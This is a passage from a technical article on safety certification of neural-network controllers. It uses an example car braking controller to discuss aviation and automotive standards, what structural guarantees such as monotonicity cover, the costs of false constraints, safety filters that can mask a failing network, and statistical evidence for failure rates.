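When existing rules do not settle a question, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the applicant agree on an answer case by case, in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe this process for the company's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests altitudes to pilots. In this function, a compact network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation.

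Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that explains how this evidence can satisfy the rules for several types of equipment. The issue paper did not relax the requirements for the network, even though the network was only one component of a larger program.

The case is a precedent, but Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The function is only advisory and is assigned level D, where DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements or for tracing code to them. The approval therefore does not show how the FAA would treat untraceable weights at level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention any structural guarantee in the evidence, though one would have been easy to add, for example by clipping the recommendation to the aircraft's maximum permitted altitude.

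Structural guarantees may suit the FAA's approach better than Europe's. The FAA has criticised the draft of ED-324 for emphasising the development process over the network that ends up in the aircraft. It wants applicants to write requirements about six characteristics of the deployed model and supply evidence for each. One is sensitivity, the change in output when an input changes, which R5 limits for the gap. Another is behaviour, including behaviour outside the intended operating conditions, where R1 still holds. For the other four, which are precision, expected error, confidence and the completeness of the data, the controller has only the evidence gathered for R6.

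Like the FAA, EASA does not give a network a lower assurance level simply because it is part of a larger system. Adding line 7 would therefore not by itself reduce the evidence required for lines 3 to 5. EASA will also initially refuse applications whose machine learning parts include items at level A or B, however strong their structural guarantees.

### Road vehicles and industry

The controller brakes a car, so ISO 26262 is the first standard that applies to it. It requires developers to trace each safety requirement to its source, to the design that implements it and to its verification. The trace table has columns for the design and the verification, and the team should add one for the source, which is the hazard or system requirement that each of R1 to R6 comes from.

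ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. It covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI system, choose the technology and architecture, manage data, test the result, monitor it in service, establish confidence in development tools and assemble the evidence into a safety argument. Architecture therefore has a recognised place, but the developer still chooses the construction. The specification contains no instruction to use non-negative weights for a requirement like R2, and no guidance on what a reviewer should check if a team uses them.

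In January 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers industrial machinery and other equipment. As a technical report, it contains information but no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle Class I with existing safety standards. Class II does not fully fit those standards, but known methods can still achieve the necessary properties. No such methods are known for Class III.

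The report does not assign classes by architecture, so a team has to argue for a class. For the braking controller, the team could reasonably claim Class II for R2 and R5, where the known methods are the sign rule and the path total, but the claim is harder to make for R6. The report also describes supervision functions that keep an AI system within safe limits, as lines 6 and 7 do. A follow-on project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

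## Judging how much of the safety argument the guarantees cover

The braking controller's trace table has eight rows. Seven lead to a line of code or a check on the weights, and only R6 depends on test results alone. A simple test shows that this does not make the safety argument seven-eighths complete.

### The constant-output test

Suppose training had set every weight on d, v and s in lines 3 and 4 to zero, the first bias to 8 and the second to 0:

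h1 = max(0, 8) = 8

h2 = max(0, 0) = 0

z = 8 + 0.5·0 = 8

The car now always brakes at 8 m/s², even on an empty road. Only R6 fails. R1 to R5 hold because this value is within the permitted range, never falls, is the same on both sides, is above 6 and doesn't change with the gap. The automated checks also pass, because zero is not negative, the paths from d add up to 0, and the checks for D1 and D2 don't depend on the trained numbers.

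If the first bias is also zero, the network never brakes, and R1 to R5 still hold because line 7 supplies the minimum. A car closing at 20 m/s on an object moving at constant speed then starts to brake at 17 metres and hits it at about 16 m/s.

The guarantees rule out certain errors, but they don't show that the controller works correctly. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, proves this in general for requirements on how an output responds to an input. A function that ignores an input neither rises nor falls with it, so it satisfies a monotonicity requirement in either direction and any Lipschitz bound on that input. For any trace table, an assessor can ask which rows a constant output would fail.

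### Hazards instead of counts

The number of traced requirements depends on how people word the requirements. Splitting R1 into an upper and a lower limit, and R2 into one requirement for the gap and one for the speed, raises the score from five out of six to seven out of eight without changing the program. In the MathWorks exercise, the three requirements traced to code and the 186 justified by the networks' size all count as implemented.

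*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, starts with the hazards instead. It studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three networks, each with its own camera, estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The team assumed level A, which is above EASA's planned initial ceiling of level C. They listed ways the system could fail, such as incorrect steering, and then wrote requirements to prevent them.

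The only low-level requirement for the network concerns its training data, which must cover all known variations that could affect the output. Paul and colleagues accept that the network may still give a wrong answer for an ordinary input it has not seen, and that requirements on the network component cannot control this. They therefore require the flight management system to announce a failure if the three networks' estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check would not catch an error that all three networks share.

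An assessor can do the same for the braking controller by listing its hazards and asking which guarantee removes each one. The percentages below are invented to show the method:

| Hazard | Share of risk | Guarantee that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Collision at a closing speed above 11.5 m/s | 45% | None, although line 7 reduces the impact |
| Collision at a lower closing speed | 10% | R4 and D1 |
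| Hard braking when nothing is close ahead | 20% | None |
| Collision with an object that the sensors miss | 20% | None |
| Braking that eases as the gap shrinks, jumps after a small change in the gap or leaves the permitted range | 5% | R1, R2 and R5 |

The 11.5 m/s limit comes from line 7. The minimum braking in that line, applied from 17 metres until contact, can cancel a closing speed of up to √132, or about 11.5 m/s, if the brakes respond at once and the object does not slow down.

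In this example, the guarantees cover five of the six original requirements but remove only 15% of the risk. R3 removes none of the listed hazards, so the assessor should ask why it is a safety requirement. Real estimates would be uncertain, but even rough ones would show how much of the argument depends on R6.

### The case for structural guarantees

Structural guarantees cover inputs that nobody has tested. Christensen and colleagues note that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) shows the advantage by training networks on noisy samples of a logarithm, a function that always rises. Ordinary networks fitted the noise, so their curves fell in places. The monotonic network's curve rose everywhere, even beyond the data, where the last few noisy points suggested otherwise.

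A curve can have the right shape but the wrong values. For example, a controller that always brakes at half the necessary rate could still meet R2. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026), a study of measurements that level off, concludes that its monotonicity constraint "does not by itself guarantee accuracy".

R2 also makes each test more informative. With an object straight ahead, the controller brakes at 2.75 m/s² when d = 15 and v = 10, so under R2 it must brake at least as hard for every shorter gap and higher closing speed.

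Structural guarantees still hold after the network is retrained, which saves work with each release. They hold because they do not depend on what the network learned, so they provide no evidence that training succeeded. A reviewer can also confirm them by reading the program, but this advantage applies mostly to the parts that were easiest to get right.

### The case against giving them much credit

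The controller has three inputs with clear physical meanings, whereas a camera image has thousands of pixels, and there is no reason a brighter pixel should lead to more braking. Invariance to shifts is one of the few exact requirements that engineers can state for images, and it does not help a network recognise a pedestrian. A review of certification methods, cited by Christensen and colleagues, found that architectural constraints, formal verification and runtime monitoring each meet only some of the objectives.

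A small controller with guarantees can limit the effect of errors from the large perception network that feeds it. For example, R1 keeps the braking within range whatever the camera network outputs. But if the camera network misses a pedestrian, the controller will not brake for them.

Guarantees may also draw attention away from evidence that is harder to assess. A reviewer given seven rows of guarantees may spend most of the meeting on signs and formulas and little of it on the driving tests. A team that can check R1 to R5 in minutes could spend the time it saves on R6, but it may not, so the assessor should ask how many hours and tests went into R6.

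Each guarantee deserves credit for the hazards it removes and the tests it makes more informative. For the braking controller, this contribution to the safety argument is useful but modest. It can be much larger for a function like ACAS Xu, which has a complete table of correct answers.

### What a false requirement costs

A false built-in requirement can also make a system worse. Most measurements of this effect come from boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees of yes-or-no questions, and from splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. Kriuk's proof covers any type of model that can ignore an input, including neural networks.

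Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, reversed the monotonic constraints on models that predict loan defaults or bankruptcies, so that a higher income, for example, could never lower the predicted risk. The five datasets, the split between training and test data and the range of settings stayed the same. Koklev measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Constraints in the right direction reduced AUC by 0.9% on average, while reversed constraints reduced it by 8.6% on average and by up to 21.2%.

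The size of the performance loss is not always enough to detect reversed constraints. On Polish bankruptcy data, constraining 41 of 64 inputs in the correct directions lowered performance by 2.3%, and reversing the directions lowered it by only about 1.6 times as much. Koklev advises leaving inputs such as age unconstrained, because their effect may change direction.

The largest loss is in Kriuk's study of 26,681 fires, which a model had to classify as controlled burns, uncontrolled burns or wildfires. Kriuk treated these as rising levels of severity. The textbook constraints were that severity never falls with temperature or wind and never rises with humidity or rain. The score averages the three classes equally, and 1 is perfect:

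| Inputs | Without constraints | With textbook constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 0.736 | 0.384 |
| Weather and location | 0.832 | 0.782 |

Always guessing "wildfire" scores 0.313. The constrained weather-only model never violated its constraints, but it correctly identified no controlled burns. Choosing the constraint directions from the training data hardly helped (the score was 0.389), which suggests that the relationship isn't monotonic in either direction. One likely reason is that people choose the weather for a controlled burn, so textbook physics does not determine the label.

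With location included, the same constraints look almost harmless because the model can rely on location instead of the weather. Kriuk therefore recommends first training two unconstrained models, one with all the inputs and one without the inputs to be constrained. If they score about the same, a small drop in score from adding the constraint doesn't show whether the constraint is true.

Simhaa and Kattumannil (2026), in *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life*, simulated a milder mistake. When the true curve was slightly non-monotonic, constraining the spline to be monotonic raised its error from 0.589 to 0.687. The constraint also raised the error when the true curve was monotonic, from 0.444 to 0.527, because the unconstrained curve was already stable. It helped when there was little data and almost nothing else limited the curve's shape, reducing the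 error from 0.713 to 0.161 in one case.

*Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (2019) trains a neural network on 1,000 samples of the sum of two squares and forces it to be monotonic in one input. A square falls and then rises, so some error is unavoidable. For x² between x = −1 and x = 1, the non-decreasing function with the lowest average squared error stays at 0.25 until x = 0.5 and then follows the curve. The false requirement makes this function constant across three-quarters of the range, and at x = −1 it returns 0.25 instead of 1.

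Data can appear to violate a requirement that is true. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) explains that few people have many missed payments, so chance can make average risk appear to fall as missed payments increase. The same can happen where the true effect becomes very small. The researchers conclude that models should enforce the requirement strictly in such cases. This is a good argument when strong outside knowledge supports the requirement, but it could also be used to excuse a false one. An assessor should ask for that knowledge and for test results from a model without the constraint. The same test results are needed for approximate symmetries such as R3.

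### How overrides can hide a failing network

Clipping and overriding can keep a car within its limits while the network gets worse. Wang (2026) calls this the filter-masking problem in *Who Earns the Safety?* and measures it in simulated building heating. Each controller's commands passed through two layers of corrective code, a safety filter and a guard that kept commands close to ones known to be safe. One network used an average of 586 kWh per run with both layers active, but its energy use reached 2.6 million kWh without the guard.

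Wang recommends recording violations before and after correction, the size of each layer's corrections, and the results of a run without the guard. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) likewise says logs must list the action a controller proposed separately from the one the system executed. It warns that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

For the braking controller, this means logging both z and the final a, and then calculating these rates:

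| Rate | How to calculate it | What an increase may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Cycles with z above 8, as a share of all cycles | The network overreacts, or conditions have changed |
| Override | Cycles in which line 7 raises the braking, as a share of cycles with v above 0 and d below 17 | The network brakes too weakly |
| Average correction | Average increase when line 7 raises the braking | The network's errors are growing |
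| Missing readings | Cycles in which line 1 reports a fault, as a share of all cycles | A sensor is failing |
| Needless braking | Brakings above 3 m/s² with nothing in the car's path, per 1,000 km | The network or a sensor reacts to things that are not there |

Line 7 often overrides even a healthy controller at low closing speeds, so the team should record normal rates at release, separately for each speed range, and investigate changes. A low rate is weak evidence on its own. The controller that always brakes at 8 has clipping and override rates of zero, because z never exceeds 8 and line 7 never has to correct it, so only the needless-braking rate shows the problem.

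*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of visited states in which the controller proposes an action outside the safe set. It interprets a high rate as a mismatch between the controller and its safety layer. But the rate is measured with the safety layer active, so the system may rarely reach the states in which the network would fail worst. Simulated runs with line 7 switched off can test the network in those states.

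*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) warns that repeatedly switching between a network and the safety controller that overrides it can itself produce undesirable behaviour, and uses the recorded interventions to retrain the network.

Correcting a network's inputs may work better than overriding its output. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared the two for drones with unreliable satellite navigation. Overriding the network's actions did not measurably improve safety. Giving the network the worst case consistent with its position readings cut near collisions by 90%, because the network could still use the avoidance manoeuvres it had learned.

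The braking controller could do this too. If the sensor reports 11.5 metres with an error of up to 1.5, the code can pass on 10 metres. At v = 10, the braking rises from 3.6 to 4.0. R2 ensures that this is at least as strong as the controller's output for the true gap.

### What statistics can add for R6

The evidence for R6 has to come from samples, because no structural guarantee could provide it. If the car passes 10,000 independent, representative scenarios without a failure, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in less than about 0.03% of such scenarios. If a car encounters one such scenario every 100 hours, that means less than one failure in about 330,000 hours.

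In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure rate and that developers use statistical tools to show that a network stays below it. Their example is a camera network for emergency braking, with a target of one failure in a billion hours, borrowed from aviation. They divide the permitted risk among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. The example is a proof of concept and has no measured results.

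Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary number of samples in advance, but they do not calculate it. The formula is

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where t is the margin of error and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With t = 10⁻⁹ and α = 0.01, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million tests a second, that would take about 73,000 years. Failure-free driving is more efficient evidence, but it would still take 4.6 billion hours, or 100,000 cars driving non-stop for more than five years. The units do not match either. The target is per hour, while the tools measure failures per input, and a controller that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour.

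The method estimates small probabilities by repeatedly making random changes to an image, recording the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time, and fitting a bell curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of exceeding a threshold, even if no sample exceeded it. On small ACAS Xu networks, the estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But agreement to within a percentage point cannot confirm an estimate near 10⁻⁹, because a percentage point is ten million times larger.

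Levy and Perl acknowledge other limits of the method. The samples have to represent real conditions, and random sampling can miss a narrow range of inputs on which the network fails badly. The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar inputs, and it no longer holds if the bell curve does not fit, if conditions change, or if the developer materially updates the system.

An assessor should therefore compare the failure rate that the evidence for R6 supports with the rate the hazard analysis requires. If the evidence falls short, adding more rows for properties like R1 to R5 won't make up the difference unless those properties remove some of the remaining hazards. The team could add an independent system that removes some of them, such as the backup controller that brakes fully when the car can only just stop, or restrict where the car may use the function and at what speeds.
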